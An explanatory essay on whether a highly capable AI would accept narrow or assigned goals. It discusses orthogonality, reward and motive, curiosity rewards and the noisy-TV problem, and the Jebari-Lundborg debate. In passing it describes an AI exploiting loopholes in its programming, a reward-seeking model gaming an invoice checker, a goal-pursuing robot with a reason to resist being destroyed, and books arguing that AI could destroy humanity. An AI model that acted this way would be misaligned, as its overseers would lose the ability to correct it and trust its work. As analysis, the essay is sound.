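# Would advanced AI be content with limited goals? The assumptions behind predictions of AI motivation

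## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Philosophers, AI researchers and readers of science fiction disagree about what a machine far more capable than a human would want. Many people expect that it would not be content with a small goal, such as making paperclips or sorting invoices, and would soon find the work beneath it and turn to something better. Others are just as confident that it would want nothing at all, because they think only animals that evolved to eat and breed have wants. Both groups infer a system's motives from its intelligence, and both inferences need further assumptions about how the system chooses its actions, how its developers trained it and which kinds of mind are possible.

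### The claim in its popular forms

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) presented a version of the claim as a risk that nobody had ruled out. He imagined a machine programmed to protect human values. As it improves its model of the world and then builds a model of itself, it comes to understand that its programmers gave it this goal. People have similarly understood since Darwin that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, and people who know this still use contraceptives. Tegmark suggested that the machine may likewise find its goal "banal or misguided" and exploit loopholes in its programming.

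Looser versions of the claim are easy to find. After reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the blogger James Wallace Harris (2015) wrote in *How Quickly Will Superintelligences Get Bored?* that a machine ten or twenty-five times as intelligent as a person would get bored. He thought it would come to understand the whole universe and run out of things to learn, a reason that had little to do with dull work. One of his readers commented on narrow goals, saying that only a badly programmed AI would fixate on paperclips and that a true superintelligence would "pass that stage in a millisecond".

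*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. People often ask Yudkowsky and Soares whether an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes would eventually get bored. In the book's online supplement, under *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, they answer that boredom is a human trait that an AI would lack by default. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises one of the book's central arguments.

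Complaints about work posted on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for their owners), are weak evidence for the claim on their own. The forum opened in late January 2026, and BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* described it as a place where agents could "vent about daily workloads". BGR also reported that a security hole let humans impersonate any agent on the site. The Independent's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook* added that owners typically give their agents personality traits, and that the agents imitate the forums in their training data, where people often complain about work.

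A more useful test appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog post from the same weeks. Suppose an agent complains that it hates its work on a cryptocurrency site. The next day its owner tells it to make money and lets it choose between another cryptocurrency site and a shop that resells goods. The test is whether the complaint predicts the choice, and it works whether or not the agent feels anything. Researchers use the term "revealed preference" for a preference they infer from a choice that the system must then carry out.

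### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve a final goal. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes a final goal as the agent's reason for being, and says the agent fits everything else it does to that goal. Filling out a tax return is an instrumental goal for most people. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that nobody would say an ordinary person has a "drive" to fill one out, but most people do it because failing to do it causes trouble that gets in the way of things they care about.

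Suppose a system can do everything an able office worker can do and much more. It can draft contracts, write software and learn languages, but its only final goal is to sort one firm's invoices into the right folders. When a supplier in Lisbon sends a bill in Portuguese, the system learns Portuguese well. It learns the language only as a means to sort the invoice, so it has no interest afterwards in reading a Portuguese novel.

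This system has a narrow goal but broad abilities, unlike a chess program, whose abilities are also narrow. Harris's reader confused narrow goals with narrow abilities when he took an obsession with paperclips for a sign of limited intelligence. Bostrom sees no contradiction in a superintelligence whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

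Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "intelligence". Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. Someone who says that a truly intelligent being would never devote itself to processing invoices often means wisdom or good taste, which already include opinions about what is worth doing.

### Four ways for a goal to be limited

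"Limited" covers four different restrictions, and a goal may have one of them without the others.

The invoice system's goal is narrow in subject because it concerns only invoices, but it may still have no upper limit. A system whose goal is to sort as many of the firm's invoices as possible would have a reason to persuade the firm's suppliers to bill in smaller instalments, because that would produce more invoices.

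A goal may also have a bounded amount, such as the 4,000 invoices that arrived in March. Such a goal is satiable if the system can meet it fully or almost fully with modest resources, and further resources add little. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the human desire for oxygen: a diver with a broken air supply will fight to reach the surface, but does not go home and stockpile canisters.

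A goal can separately be limited in time or effort. The firm might want the system to work on one computer until five o'clock on Friday, however many invoices remain. *Task goal*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, defines a "task" as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task by this definition, because every extra paperclip counts, wherever and whenever the system makes it.

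Finally, someone else may have assigned the goal. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) distinguishes an AI that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users from one that directs itself and plans for the long term. Assignment restricts who chooses the work, but the work can still be enormous. An assigned goal also need not become a final goal. A system may sort invoices because it wants to do what the accounts manager asks. Sorting is then instrumental, and the system will drop it as soon as the manager asks for train tickets instead. An observer who saw only the switch might wrongly conclude that the system had tired of sorting invoices.

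### Three questions in the word "content"

Saying that the invoice system would be "content" could mean that it would keep its goal, that it would stop once it had met the goal, or that it would accept an assignment even though it wanted other things. It could also mean that the system would feel contented, which is the only one of the four meanings that depends on consciousness.

The answers depend on the system, so the table below compares four that might do the same job. A maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value, as measured by its own goal. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected value passes a set threshold. The answers apply only if each system plans competently toward its final goal and nobody alters that goal from outside.

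| What the system wants | Does it keep its final goal? | Does it stop? | Does it accept assignments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many sorted invoices as possible (a maximiser) | Yes | No, since more invoices are always better | Only those that lead to more sorted invoices |
| March's invoices sorted, by any plan with a 95% chance of success (a satisficer) | Yes | It can, since a modest plan is good enough | It has no motive of its own to accept or to refuse |
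| To prove theorems; it sorts invoices in return for computing time | Yes, and sorting was never that goal | It stops sorting when the computing time runs out | Yes, while the exchange is worth it |
| To do what the accounts manager asks | Yes, though its tasks change daily | Yes, when the manager says so | Yes |

The paperclip maximiser, the standard example in this debate, behaves like the first of these systems. It never tires of paperclips and never stops making them. The encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* grants that this behaviour may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence, and that it would be stupidity in a human being, since it sacrifices love, variety and life itself. But the maximiser doesn't value those things. It also wouldn't gain by changing its goal because, as Bostrom argues, an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has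 them later. So the maximiser is content with its goal but never has enough paperclips, and predicting that it will "be satisfied with paperclips" doesn't settle whether it will leave the rest of the world alone.

A goal with a bounded amount does not guarantee that a system will stop either. Bostrom points out that a maximiser whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on checking its count indefinitely if checking carried no penalty.

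The theorem-proving system is closest to what people seem to imagine when they picture a brilliant machine doing dull work. It would rather be doing something else, but it still does the invoices. Most accountants do too, though few have sorted invoices as a final goal. A worker can want other things and still do an assigned job reliably for years. Whether wanting other things leads to refusal depends on what the worker gets in return and what else it could do.

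### How a language model is made

Bostrom's examples start from a system with a known final goal. Developers build language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, by training them in stages, not by writing a final goal into them.

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually follows more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the network can continue almost any document, whether an accounting manual or a novel about a clerk who hates accounting, but it does not yet have a settled character.

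Developers then train the model to play a character, called a persona, which is usually a helpful assistant with a stable manner and certain rules. They may train it to imitate sample conversations. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

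Training does not completely fix the persona, because the text the model receives while it works also shapes it. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent whose Indonesian owner used it to remind his family to pray five times a day. When another agent wrote about what it was like to move from one underlying model to another, this one replied with an Islamic perspective. The blogger saw no evidence that the agent had a religion, but thought its daily work had given it a distinct personality, at least until its context changed.

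A model that processes invoices therefore has an instruction in its prompt and a persona that may enact pleasure in being useful. We need experiments to find out whether it also has a final goal in Bostrom's sense, one that persists between jobs and governs everything else it does.

### Why reward need not be what the model wants

Training a model with reward does not mean that the model wants reward. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to decide how to change the model's weights, and the model usually does not receive it as an input. The change strengthens whatever processes inside the network produced the high-scoring behaviour.

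Many different processes could produce the same behavior. Suppose developers train a model to sort invoices, using a checking program that awards a point for each invoice in the right folder. The model might score well because it aims to file invoices correctly, to please the accounts manager, or to earn points, or because it has acquired sorting habits with no lasting aim behind them. While the checker is accurate, the score may be the same in each case. Now suppose the checker reads only the first page of each invoice, and the second page sometimes shows that the invoice belongs in a different folder. A model that aims to file invoices correctly will read the second page, but one that aims to earn points has no reason to.

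A model might still come to want reward. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive that developers could easily satisfy, and reports that existing models have shown various signs of such motives. If a model wanted a high score from a grader, its developers could arrange one. Reward-seeking is therefore a hypothesis about particular models, with evidence for and against it.

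The same gap between behaviour and motive complicates a question in another post on that forum, *Where I'm at with AI risk*. The post accepts that a superintelligence could have a "simple, dumb goal", but asks why training would produce one instead of constrained, human-like goals, since killing everyone would presumably earn a massive penalty. A model may well learn human-like goals. But the penalty acts on what the model does in training, and more than one set of goals can lead to good behaviour there.

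### Five routes to discontent, and one to indifference

People reach the prediction of discontent by five routes:

- Boredom: a quick mind exhausts a narrow job and goes looking for novelty.
- General desires: a system that can do almost anything must also want many things.
- Reflection: a system that examines its goal will see that the goal is trivial and drop it.
- Expansion of means: a system keeps its small goal but seeks ever more resources to secure it, since very different final goals call for the same means (the claim of instrumental convergence).
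- Inheritance from human data: a model that learns from human writing picks up the human dislike of drudgery.

These assumptions answer different questions. Under boredom and reflection, the invoice system would give up its goal. Under expansion of means, it would keep the goal but would not stop working toward it. General desires and inheritance mostly concern a system that wants other things from the start, so they are relevant to whether it would accept the work.

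The prediction that a superintelligence would want nothing often relies on the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of Bostrom's book. Pinker was asking why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. His premise that goals are extraneous to intelligence is close to Bostrom's own, and it implies that intelligence does not supply goals. To conclude that the system has no goals, one must also assume that nothing else supplies them, including its designers, training data and rewards.

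The claim also requires that a system can do long and difficult work without goals. But a system that processes invoices for a week has to notice a misfiled bill, work out what went wrong and fix it, which already involves steering towards a result. A more defensible version is that the system would have goals during each job but none of its own that outlast it. That is possible, but it is a prediction about the effects of training. Bostrom observes that an artificial mind *need not* care about food, rivals or its own survival, but this does not establish what a model trained on human writing *will* care about.

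## Whether intelligence brings boredom

People who sort invoices all day get bored, and clever people may get bored sooner. Whether a clever machine would get bored too depends on what boredom does for people and whether a machine would need something with the same function.

### What boredom does in people

Psychologists who model the mind as a decision-maker link boredom to opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by continuing the current task. *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* compares boredom to a meter that shows when an activity yields too little information or reward.

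Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, give this idea a mathematical form. They separate boredom from mental fatigue. Fatigue, in their model, reflects the value of pausing to think over what one already knows, and boredom reflects the value of going out to learn something new. The model scores each action a person could take:

total value = Q + VOI

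Q is the reward the person expects from the action, given what they know now. VOI, the value of information, is the extra reward they can expect later because the action taught them something. Agrawal and colleagues approximate it like this:

VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much the new information would improve a later choice, on average. Need is how often the person expects to face that choice again, with distant occasions counting for less. A person gets bored when the current task has a lower total value than something else they could be doing.

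Their example has two options. One always yields 1 unit. The other's yield starts at 0 and rises or falls by 1 each round with equal probability, so its average stays at 0 and a person who looked only at Q would never pick it. But the longer the person ignores it, the further its yield may have moved. After two rounds, there is a one-in-four chance that it yields 2. A person who tries it then gives up 1 unit on average. If ten rounds remain afterwards, a person who finds it at 2 can expect at least 10 extra units from staying with it. A quarter of that is 2.5 units, so trying it is worthwhile. If only two rounds remain, the expected benefit is half a unit, so the person should stay with the first option.

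Experiments by Geana and colleagues, which Agrawal and colleagues use as evidence, fit this picture fairly well. Volunteers had to predict the next number in a series. In some series the numbers clustered around a fixed average, in some they were completely random, and in some the volunteers saw the answer beforehand. People reported more boredom when they were learning less. When they could switch freely, they spent the most time on the series with an average to learn, even though the series that showed the answers offered more reward.

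In another of these experiments, volunteers who knew that an interesting task was coming next found their current task more boring, even though they couldn't switch to it early. Human boredom apparently responds even to alternatives that a person can't choose.

The model also takes as given what a person finds rewarding. Copying out references is dull because it serves few of the goals people have, and it becomes less boring when good performance earns money for charity. The invoice system described earlier has sorting as its final goal, so its Q is high, while an accountant's is low. The model gives no reason to expect the two to be equally bored.

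### When leaving pays

Suppose a task yields 10 units of value in its first hour, then 8, 6 and 4 in the next three, and the alternatives yield 5 units an hour. An agent that wants as much value as possible should stay while the next hour of the task yields more than an hour of something else, so it should leave after three hours. It will then have 29 units after four hours, compared with 28 if it had stayed.

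Suppose a firm starts an instance, a single running copy of a model, for this task alone and shuts it down afterwards. The instance has no alternatives, so an hour of anything else is worth 0. An hour of the same declining task is worth more than 0 whether it yields four units or one, so under the same rule the instance never leaves.

Ability affects the result by changing what the alternatives yield. If the alternatives yielded 9 units an hour, the agent would leave after the first hour. Better offers may be part of why able people quit dull jobs sooner. But the agent's own goals determine what an alternative is worth to it. The invoice system may be able to compose an opera, but doing so wouldn't get any invoices sorted, so it is worth 0 to this system.

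Agrawal and colleagues also assume that a person can do only a limited number of demanding tasks at once. But a firm can run a thousand copies of a model, and a copy that sorts invoices doesn't stop another from proving theorems. Computing time still costs money, but the firm pays for it and decides how to use it, so the firm bears the opportunity cost.

An agent with internet access and a long session does have alternatives, though, and a model that had acquired human-like boredom might respond even to alternatives it couldn't pursue, as Geana's volunteers did. Experiments could test whether current models show tedium aversion, meaning that they choose the shorter version of a task more often when it is mechanical than when it is creative.

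### Curiosity as a reward

Developers can build something like boredom into a machine. They have a practical reason to try, because many tasks give an agent almost no feedback. Imagine an agent in a maze that earns a point at the exit and nothing anywhere else. At first it moves at random, and it may never reach the exit, so it never learns which moves were good. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls such sparse rewards a major obstacle to exploration. Developers can add an intrinsic motivation, a built-in reward for novelty, surprise or learning:

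total reward = task reward + b × curiosity reward

The number b sets how much curiosity counts. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions of the curiosity reward in 1991, which *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares. Both use a prediction model, a part of the system that guesses what the agent will observe next. One version pays the agent for prediction error:

curiosity reward = (what the agent observed − what it predicted)²

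The other pays for learning progress:

curiosity reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose the prediction model's error in one corridor falls from 8 to 4, then to 2 and to 1, as an agent visits it repeatedly. An agent rewarded for prediction error receives 8, 4, 2 and 1 on successive visits, while one rewarded for learning progress receives 4, 2 and 1, the size of each drop in error. In both cases the reward shrinks, and the agent goes elsewhere.

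The two agents behave differently if another corridor ends at a television showing random static. Neither can predict the static, so the error stays at, say, 9 on every visit. The agent rewarded for prediction error receives 9 each time and never has a reason to leave, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. The agent rewarded for learning progress receives nothing on average.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the problem on working agents. With no reward except prediction error, agents learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario. When the researchers added a noisy TV to a maze, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently with enough training. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the TV and could watch it at any time. Only one of the curiosity methods in that test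 did better than an agent with no curiosity reward.

Rewarding learning progress was the first proposed fix, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), but progress is hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* points out that a single round of learning can seem to reduce the error anywhere, even on pure noise, and that an agent rewarded this way can do worse than one that wanders at random. *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which also rewards improvement in the model, still described the problem as open in 2025.

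Schmidhuber presented his work as a way to build boredom as well as curiosity. One of his early papers, cited in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), is titled *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he restated the idea in terms of compression. A computer that finds a pattern in data can store the data in less space, and his agent earns reward for each new pattern that saves space. It loses interest in things it can already compress and in things that seem impossible to compress.

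For an agent of this kind, the popular prediction is partly right. A faster learner exhausts the patterns in 4,000 invoices sooner, and its curiosity reward then runs out. But a more capable learner may also have more to learn, because it can find patterns where a weaker one sees only noise. What bores these agents depends on the reward formula their developers chose. An agent rewarded for prediction error, for example, might never tire of a stack of illegible scans.

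In Schmidhuber's version, novelty also comes second to external reward. The agent pursues novelty when it has no external reward to earn, or knows no way to earn more. An invoice system built this way would look for something new after sorting the pile, but novelty would give it no reason to stop halfway through.

### Exploring as a means, and novelty for its own sake

Any agent that doesn't know the best way to do its job has a reason to explore. The invoice system might try five text-recognition programs on 20 invoices each, then use the most accurate one on the other 3,900. If the suppliers changed their forms, it might run the trial again. A trial is useful to the system only insofar as it improves the sorting, so the system has no reason to run one if no result would change its choice. An agent that valued novelty for its own sake might try a sixth program even after learning that it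 was no better.

Yudkowsky relies on this distinction in a January 2009 essay, which MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* summarises. He counts boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities that matter most to a worthwhile future.

He also thinks boredom is a more peculiar trait than it seems. People want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, even if the shade of the pixels changes, but they don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, however often they do them. Evolution favoured a liking for novelty because it made our ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake.

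Boredom helps people decide when to try something new, but Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to manage exploration without getting bored. It would put some resources into finding better ways to make paperclips and use the best known method in the meantime. As the search turned up less, it would search less, until it was only repeating one method.

This argument makes the calculation look easier than it is. Agrawal and colleagues note that computing the value of information exactly is usually intractable, so a real agent has to use shortcuts. One well-known shortcut gives each option this bonus:

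VOI = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the total number of trials so far and nᵢ is the number in which the agent chose that option. After 100 trials, an option chosen 96 times gets a bonus of about 0.31, and one chosen 4 times gets about 1.52. An agent that used this rule would keep going back to neglected options, perhaps long after it had anything useful to learn from them, and to an observer this could look a lot like boredom.

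So a capable machine with limited computing power may well need a rough rule for trying different options. But this rule changes only how the machine pursues its goal, because the options are all ways of earning the same reward. The invoice system would go back to a text-recognition program it hadn't used for a while, but it wouldn't start writing novels.

### Titanium cubes and the digits of pi

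In answer to the question about titanium cubes, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies adds that even an AI that did get bored wouldn't be bored by the same things as a human. For example, an agent rewarded for prediction error can watch static indefinitely, which would bore most people. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the question's assumption that the AI makes cubes because it mistakes them for fun. Without that mistake, it has nothing to correct when it learns that they aren't. Intelligence alone is therefore no reason to expect boredom, though a language model might still pick it up from human writing.

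Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel had an earlier argument on the same subject in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). They disagreed about Bostrom's claims that a superintelligence could place final value on nothing but calculating the decimals of pi, and that such a machine would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which studied AI safety, and Goertzel was developing AI systems of his own.

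Goertzel argued that a superintelligence is unlikely to have the goal of calculating decimals, because the task doesn't require superintelligence. If someone built one with that goal and connected it to the real world, he thought the goal would probably get "subverted" and be replaced by a "less idiotic" one. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in practice some levels of intelligence occur with some goals much more often than with others. Muehlhauser couldn't see why a system would decide that its goal was stupid and change it, a question that is more about how a system reflects on its goals than about boredom.

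One reader of the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* commented that pi was a terrible example of a boring subject. People with no built-in interest in pi happily spend their lives hunting for sequences in its digits, proving theorems about it, inventing faster algorithms and building supercomputers to run them. Another reader objected, correctly, that Goertzel had never mentioned boredom. A further comment read "subverted" more plainly, to mean that the makers or the government might shut the machine down, since silly goals don't attract funding. The goal would then disappear without the machine ever losing interest in it.

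A goal with a narrow subject, such as the mathematics of pi, can still offer endless novelty. That novelty is in the theorems and algorithms, but the goal of Bostrom's machine is to produce digits. By Schmidhuber's measure, the digits are dull for almost any learner, because they look random to one that doesn't know how to calculate them, and one that does know can replace them all with a short program. Bostrom's machine would study the theorems and algorithms only as long as they helped it produce more digits. If its goal were novelty instead, it might become absorbed in the theorems and neglect the digits.

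### The case for built-in novelty-seeking

Open-endedness researchers study systems that keep producing new things instead of settling on one solution. Many of them think a very capable system would need a built-in drive towards novelty. Reaching a hard goal may require discoveries whose use nobody can see in advance, and an agent that follows only measurable progress will miss them. An agent that is rewarded by novelty learns skills before their use is clear.

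The Atari and Mario results support this on a small scale, but games are a favourable test because they reward curiosity more than jobs such as accounting usually do. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes that designers arrange games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so curiosity and a high score tend to go together.

In *Intelligence Reconsidered*, Rao contrasts thinking as a means, which stops once it has achieved its purpose, with thinking that continues because the thinker enjoys it. His example of the first kind is a sea creature that uses its brain to find a rock to live on and then eats the brain. He expects a mediocre mind that enjoys thinking to get more thinking done than a brilliant one that wants to be finished. But he also describes building an AI that thinks because it likes to as an interesting project, which suggests that this enjoyment doesn't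 come automatically with intelligence.

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) draws on the work of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. They see intelligence as a system's continuing development together with its surroundings, with no fixed reward at the centre. Goertzel adds that a system that insists on passing its goals to its successors has fewer designs to choose from than a rival that will build any successor, so the rival should usually outcompete it. He also points out that people will design and teach the AI systems they build, so these systems won't be random picks from all possible minds.

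These arguments have some force as predictions about which systems will exist. If novelty-seeking makes systems more capable, developers will have a commercial reason to build it in, and the most capable systems may well be curious. But it doesn't follow that a system without the drive will acquire it by becoming more intelligent. Similarly, the competition Goertzel describes could replace the invoice system with something more adventurous without giving the invoice system any reason to want that.

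Language models don't clearly support either side. In pretraining, a model gains very broad abilities without choosing its training text or being rewarded for seeking out surprises. But curious people made many of the discoveries described in that text. A system that had to go well beyond what people already know might need more curiosity of its own.

### Whether the drive would outlast training

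If developers do train a system with a curiosity reward, the behaviour that the reward strengthened can remain after training ends and they fix the weights, even though the system no longer receives the reward. For example, an agent that learned to walk to the television may keep walking to it.

As with the invoice checker, researchers can't determine the agent's motive from good training scores. It may explore only where exploring helps, or it may want new experiences as a final goal. To find out, researchers could give the agent a job it already knows how to do, place something new and irrelevant nearby, and measure how much of the job's reward the agent gives up to investigate.

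An agent with a lasting preference for novelty would tire of repetition only if it kept some record of what it had already done. In the maze, the corridor became less rewarding because the prediction model learned from every visit. A language model with fixed weights that starts a new session without notes has no record of earlier invoices, so the four-thousandth is as new to it as the first. A long session could provide that record, as could notes carried between sessions.

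Developers can also design the reward so that an agent is less likely to seek novelty for its own sake. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that an agent with an ordinary curiosity reward does best by watching the noisy TV, even though this provides no useful information. The paper describes an alternative that in effect rewards changes in prediction error instead of the error itself. If the error is 9 in front of the TV and 2 elsewhere, the agent gains 7 when it turns towards the TV, gains nothing while it watches, and loses 7 when it turns away. Ignoring any discount for delay, these rewards add up to zero. Curiosity can then guide the agent's early exploration without rewarding it for watching the TV indefinitely, although an agent whose training stops early may keep some habits it picked up by then.

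## Whether general ability requires general desires

People with many abilities usually have many interests, so it is natural to expect the same of a machine that can do almost anything. Such a machine might treat a routine task, such as processing invoices, as a distraction. One philosophical argument also connects general ability with desire, but it supports a narrower conclusion.

### Productive desires

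In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) try to rule out one scenario, in which a specialised AI keeps improving itself until it suddenly becomes a general agent. They call an agent general if it can act in many different kinds of situation, as a dog can but a thermostat can't.

They start from a standard account of action, named after the philosopher David Hume, in which an agent needs both beliefs and desires to act. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, so improving an agent's beliefs doesn't give it anything to pursue. They define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This doesn't require feelings, so even the thermostat in this sense desires to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain value.

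Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A hungry rabbit that notices some salad forms a new desire to eat the salad, and elsewhere its hunger would lead it to want something else. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, has a much less productive desire. They describe the program as wanting to get the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. That desire can make it want to move a particular pawn, but not to do anything away from the board. If AlphaZero wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

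The argument then has four steps:

1. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. The world can confirm or correct an agent's beliefs, but an agent can get new desires by itself only from desires it already has. Looking out of the window can tell me that it is raining, but it can't make me want rain.
3. A desire that comes from another desire is never more productive than its source. Wanting to move the pawn can't produce a desire to win the game.
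4. So an agent with only unproductive desires can't become a general agent by improving itself.

An outside influence can still supply productive desires. Jebari and Lundborg mention programmers and natural selection.

This doesn't imply that a general agent must want many things. Jebari and Lundborg consider the desire to make as many paperclips as possible very productive, because it can lead to different actions in almost any situation. An AI with this desire would even want to beat AlphaZero at chess if it thought that winning would get it more paperclips. On their account, therefore, one final goal with a narrow subject is enough for general agency.

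Productivity depends more on what the goal refers to than on how interesting it is. People would describe both the invoice system discussed earlier and a program that reads a scanned page and outputs a folder number as sorting invoices. If the program has a desire at all, the desire concerns only that output. The invoice system wants the firm's invoices to be in the right folders, so it might telephone a supplier about a missing page.

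Jebari and Lundborg think people often credit machines with the second kind of goal when they have only the first. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to want a clean room, but it may only be following a rule to change direction when it bumps into something. They make the same point about Tegmark's example of a computer that earns reward when its character saves sheep in a maze, where a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark thinks the computer learns to preserve itself. Jebari and Lundborg answer that it has only learned which sequence of moves scores best, and that it wouldn't avoid other predators. That may be true of a computer that practises in one maze. It would take experiments to find out whether it would still be true after practice in thousands of different mazes, because the definition of desire can't settle that.

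They also consider a system of limited intelligence that already wants to do something productive, such as turn iron ore into pig iron. As it learned more, it might discover ore under a town and plan to remove the town. They agree that building such a system would be reckless, but think nobody is likely to build one by mistake. They say they don't make a thorough case for the second claim, but it is the part of their position that matters most to a developer who isn't sure what a trained system wants.

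### The reply

*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* begins by pointing out that the published article misquotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The article has "its goals" instead of "goals", so a specialist could count as superintelligent as long as it achieves the one thing it wants. In Legg and Hutter's definition, each environment has its own goal, given by a reward function, and an agent has to do well across all of them, so a program that could only play chess would score badly.

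The correct definition also helps separate ability from desire. An agent scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure if it can pursue whichever goal the environment gives it. The measure doesn't cover what the agent would want if nobody gave it a goal.

Perhaps Jebari and Lundborg meant to introduce a new concept, intelligence relative to a set of desires. The reply's objection is that a rock would then be superintelligent if its goal were to behave like a rock. Requiring a superintelligence to do better than humans doesn't rule out the rock, because humans are bad at doing nothing. They have to eat and sleep, and they get bored.

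The next objection concerns thermostats and vacuum cleaners. The reply would say that engineers designed the vacuum cleaner to clean rooms, without mentioning its desires, since "unproductive desires" add nothing to the explanation and would allow rocks to have desires too. The reply treats this as mostly a dispute about words, but one of its readers gave an example that makes the distinction seem more useful. A robot trying to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it has a reason to stop people from destroying it, while a robot that twitches only because its code makes it twitch does not.

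The most serious objection is to the second step of the argument. If desires come only from other desires, an AI could never have got its first one. The reply says that Jebari and Lundborg fail to distinguish between two ways of acquiring a desire. An agent can form an instrumental goal from what it already wants, or something can change the agent itself. When developers train an AI to play StarCraft, a strategy video game, the network starts with no desires and ends up wanting to win because the training algorithm has changed its parameters.

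One can describe the network and its training algorithm as two systems or as one. If they are one system, it starts without general agency and may develop it in a complex enough training environment. That looks like the spontaneous emergence that Jebari and Lundborg consider impossible. They could answer that a system containing a training algorithm was a general agent from the start. But Bostrom's example of spontaneous emergence was an evolutionary search, which is also an optimisation process, so this answer would remove their disagreement with him.

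Jebari and Lundborg could make a better defence. They allow desires to come from outside, and they describe natural selection as a kind of programmer, so they can count a training algorithm as an outside influence too. Their conclusion would still hold, but it is less reassuring than they suggest, because developers can choose a training algorithm without knowing which desires it will produce. Another reader of the reply pointed out that a language model might learn to behave like an agent simply by predicting text that agents wrote. In each case the desires come from training, and neither side gives a reason to expect them to multiply as the system becomes more capable.

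### Whether a fixed goal prevents general intelligence

*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a forum essay from the time of the language model GPT-3, distinguishes two classes of systems by how they learn. Developers build systems in the first class, such as AlphaGo, around one final goal and adjust them step by step to achieve it better. Systems in the second class, which includes human brains and GPT-3, learn a model of the world without aiming at any particular task. The essay predicts that general intelligence will come from the second class.

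To explain why, the essay describes every possible setting of a system's parameters as a point in a landscape, where lower points are better at the task. Training moves the system downhill. This works for Go because every stone on the board matters to the result and there is a fairly smooth way down. A system that had to learn about the whole natural world by trying to make more paperclips would face a jagged landscape with no usable path, because most of what it observed would be only distantly related to paperclips. Dogs, for instance, have little to do with paperclips, so the essay argues that the system would probably never develop the concept of a dog.

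The essay still allows the second class to have something like motives. In its simplified picture of the brain, the older parts push the neocortex towards food, drink and sex without controlling what it learns. People usually give in to these pressures, but they don't have to. The essay suggests that developers may only be able to put similar, inexact pressures on a general AI.

Its author gives the whole argument low confidence, and the two classes are less distinct than they seem. GPT-3's pretraining also adjusted the model towards one narrow objective, predicting the next word. This produced broad knowledge because the text covered nearly everything, and knowing something about dogs makes it easier to predict a sentence about dogs. Developers can also combine the two classes by training a model on broad text first and on one particular job afterwards. The essay gives a good reason to doubt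 that training only on paperclips would produce general ability, but a system can learn from one source and get its goal from another.

### Sorting every invoice correctly

The invoice system shows how much knowledge a narrow goal can use. Suppose that 3,880 of March's 4,000 invoices follow familiar patterns. If the system's goal is to put only 97% of them in the right folders, it can sort these and put the rest anywhere. If its goal is to put every invoice in the right folder, it also has to work out where the other 120 belong.

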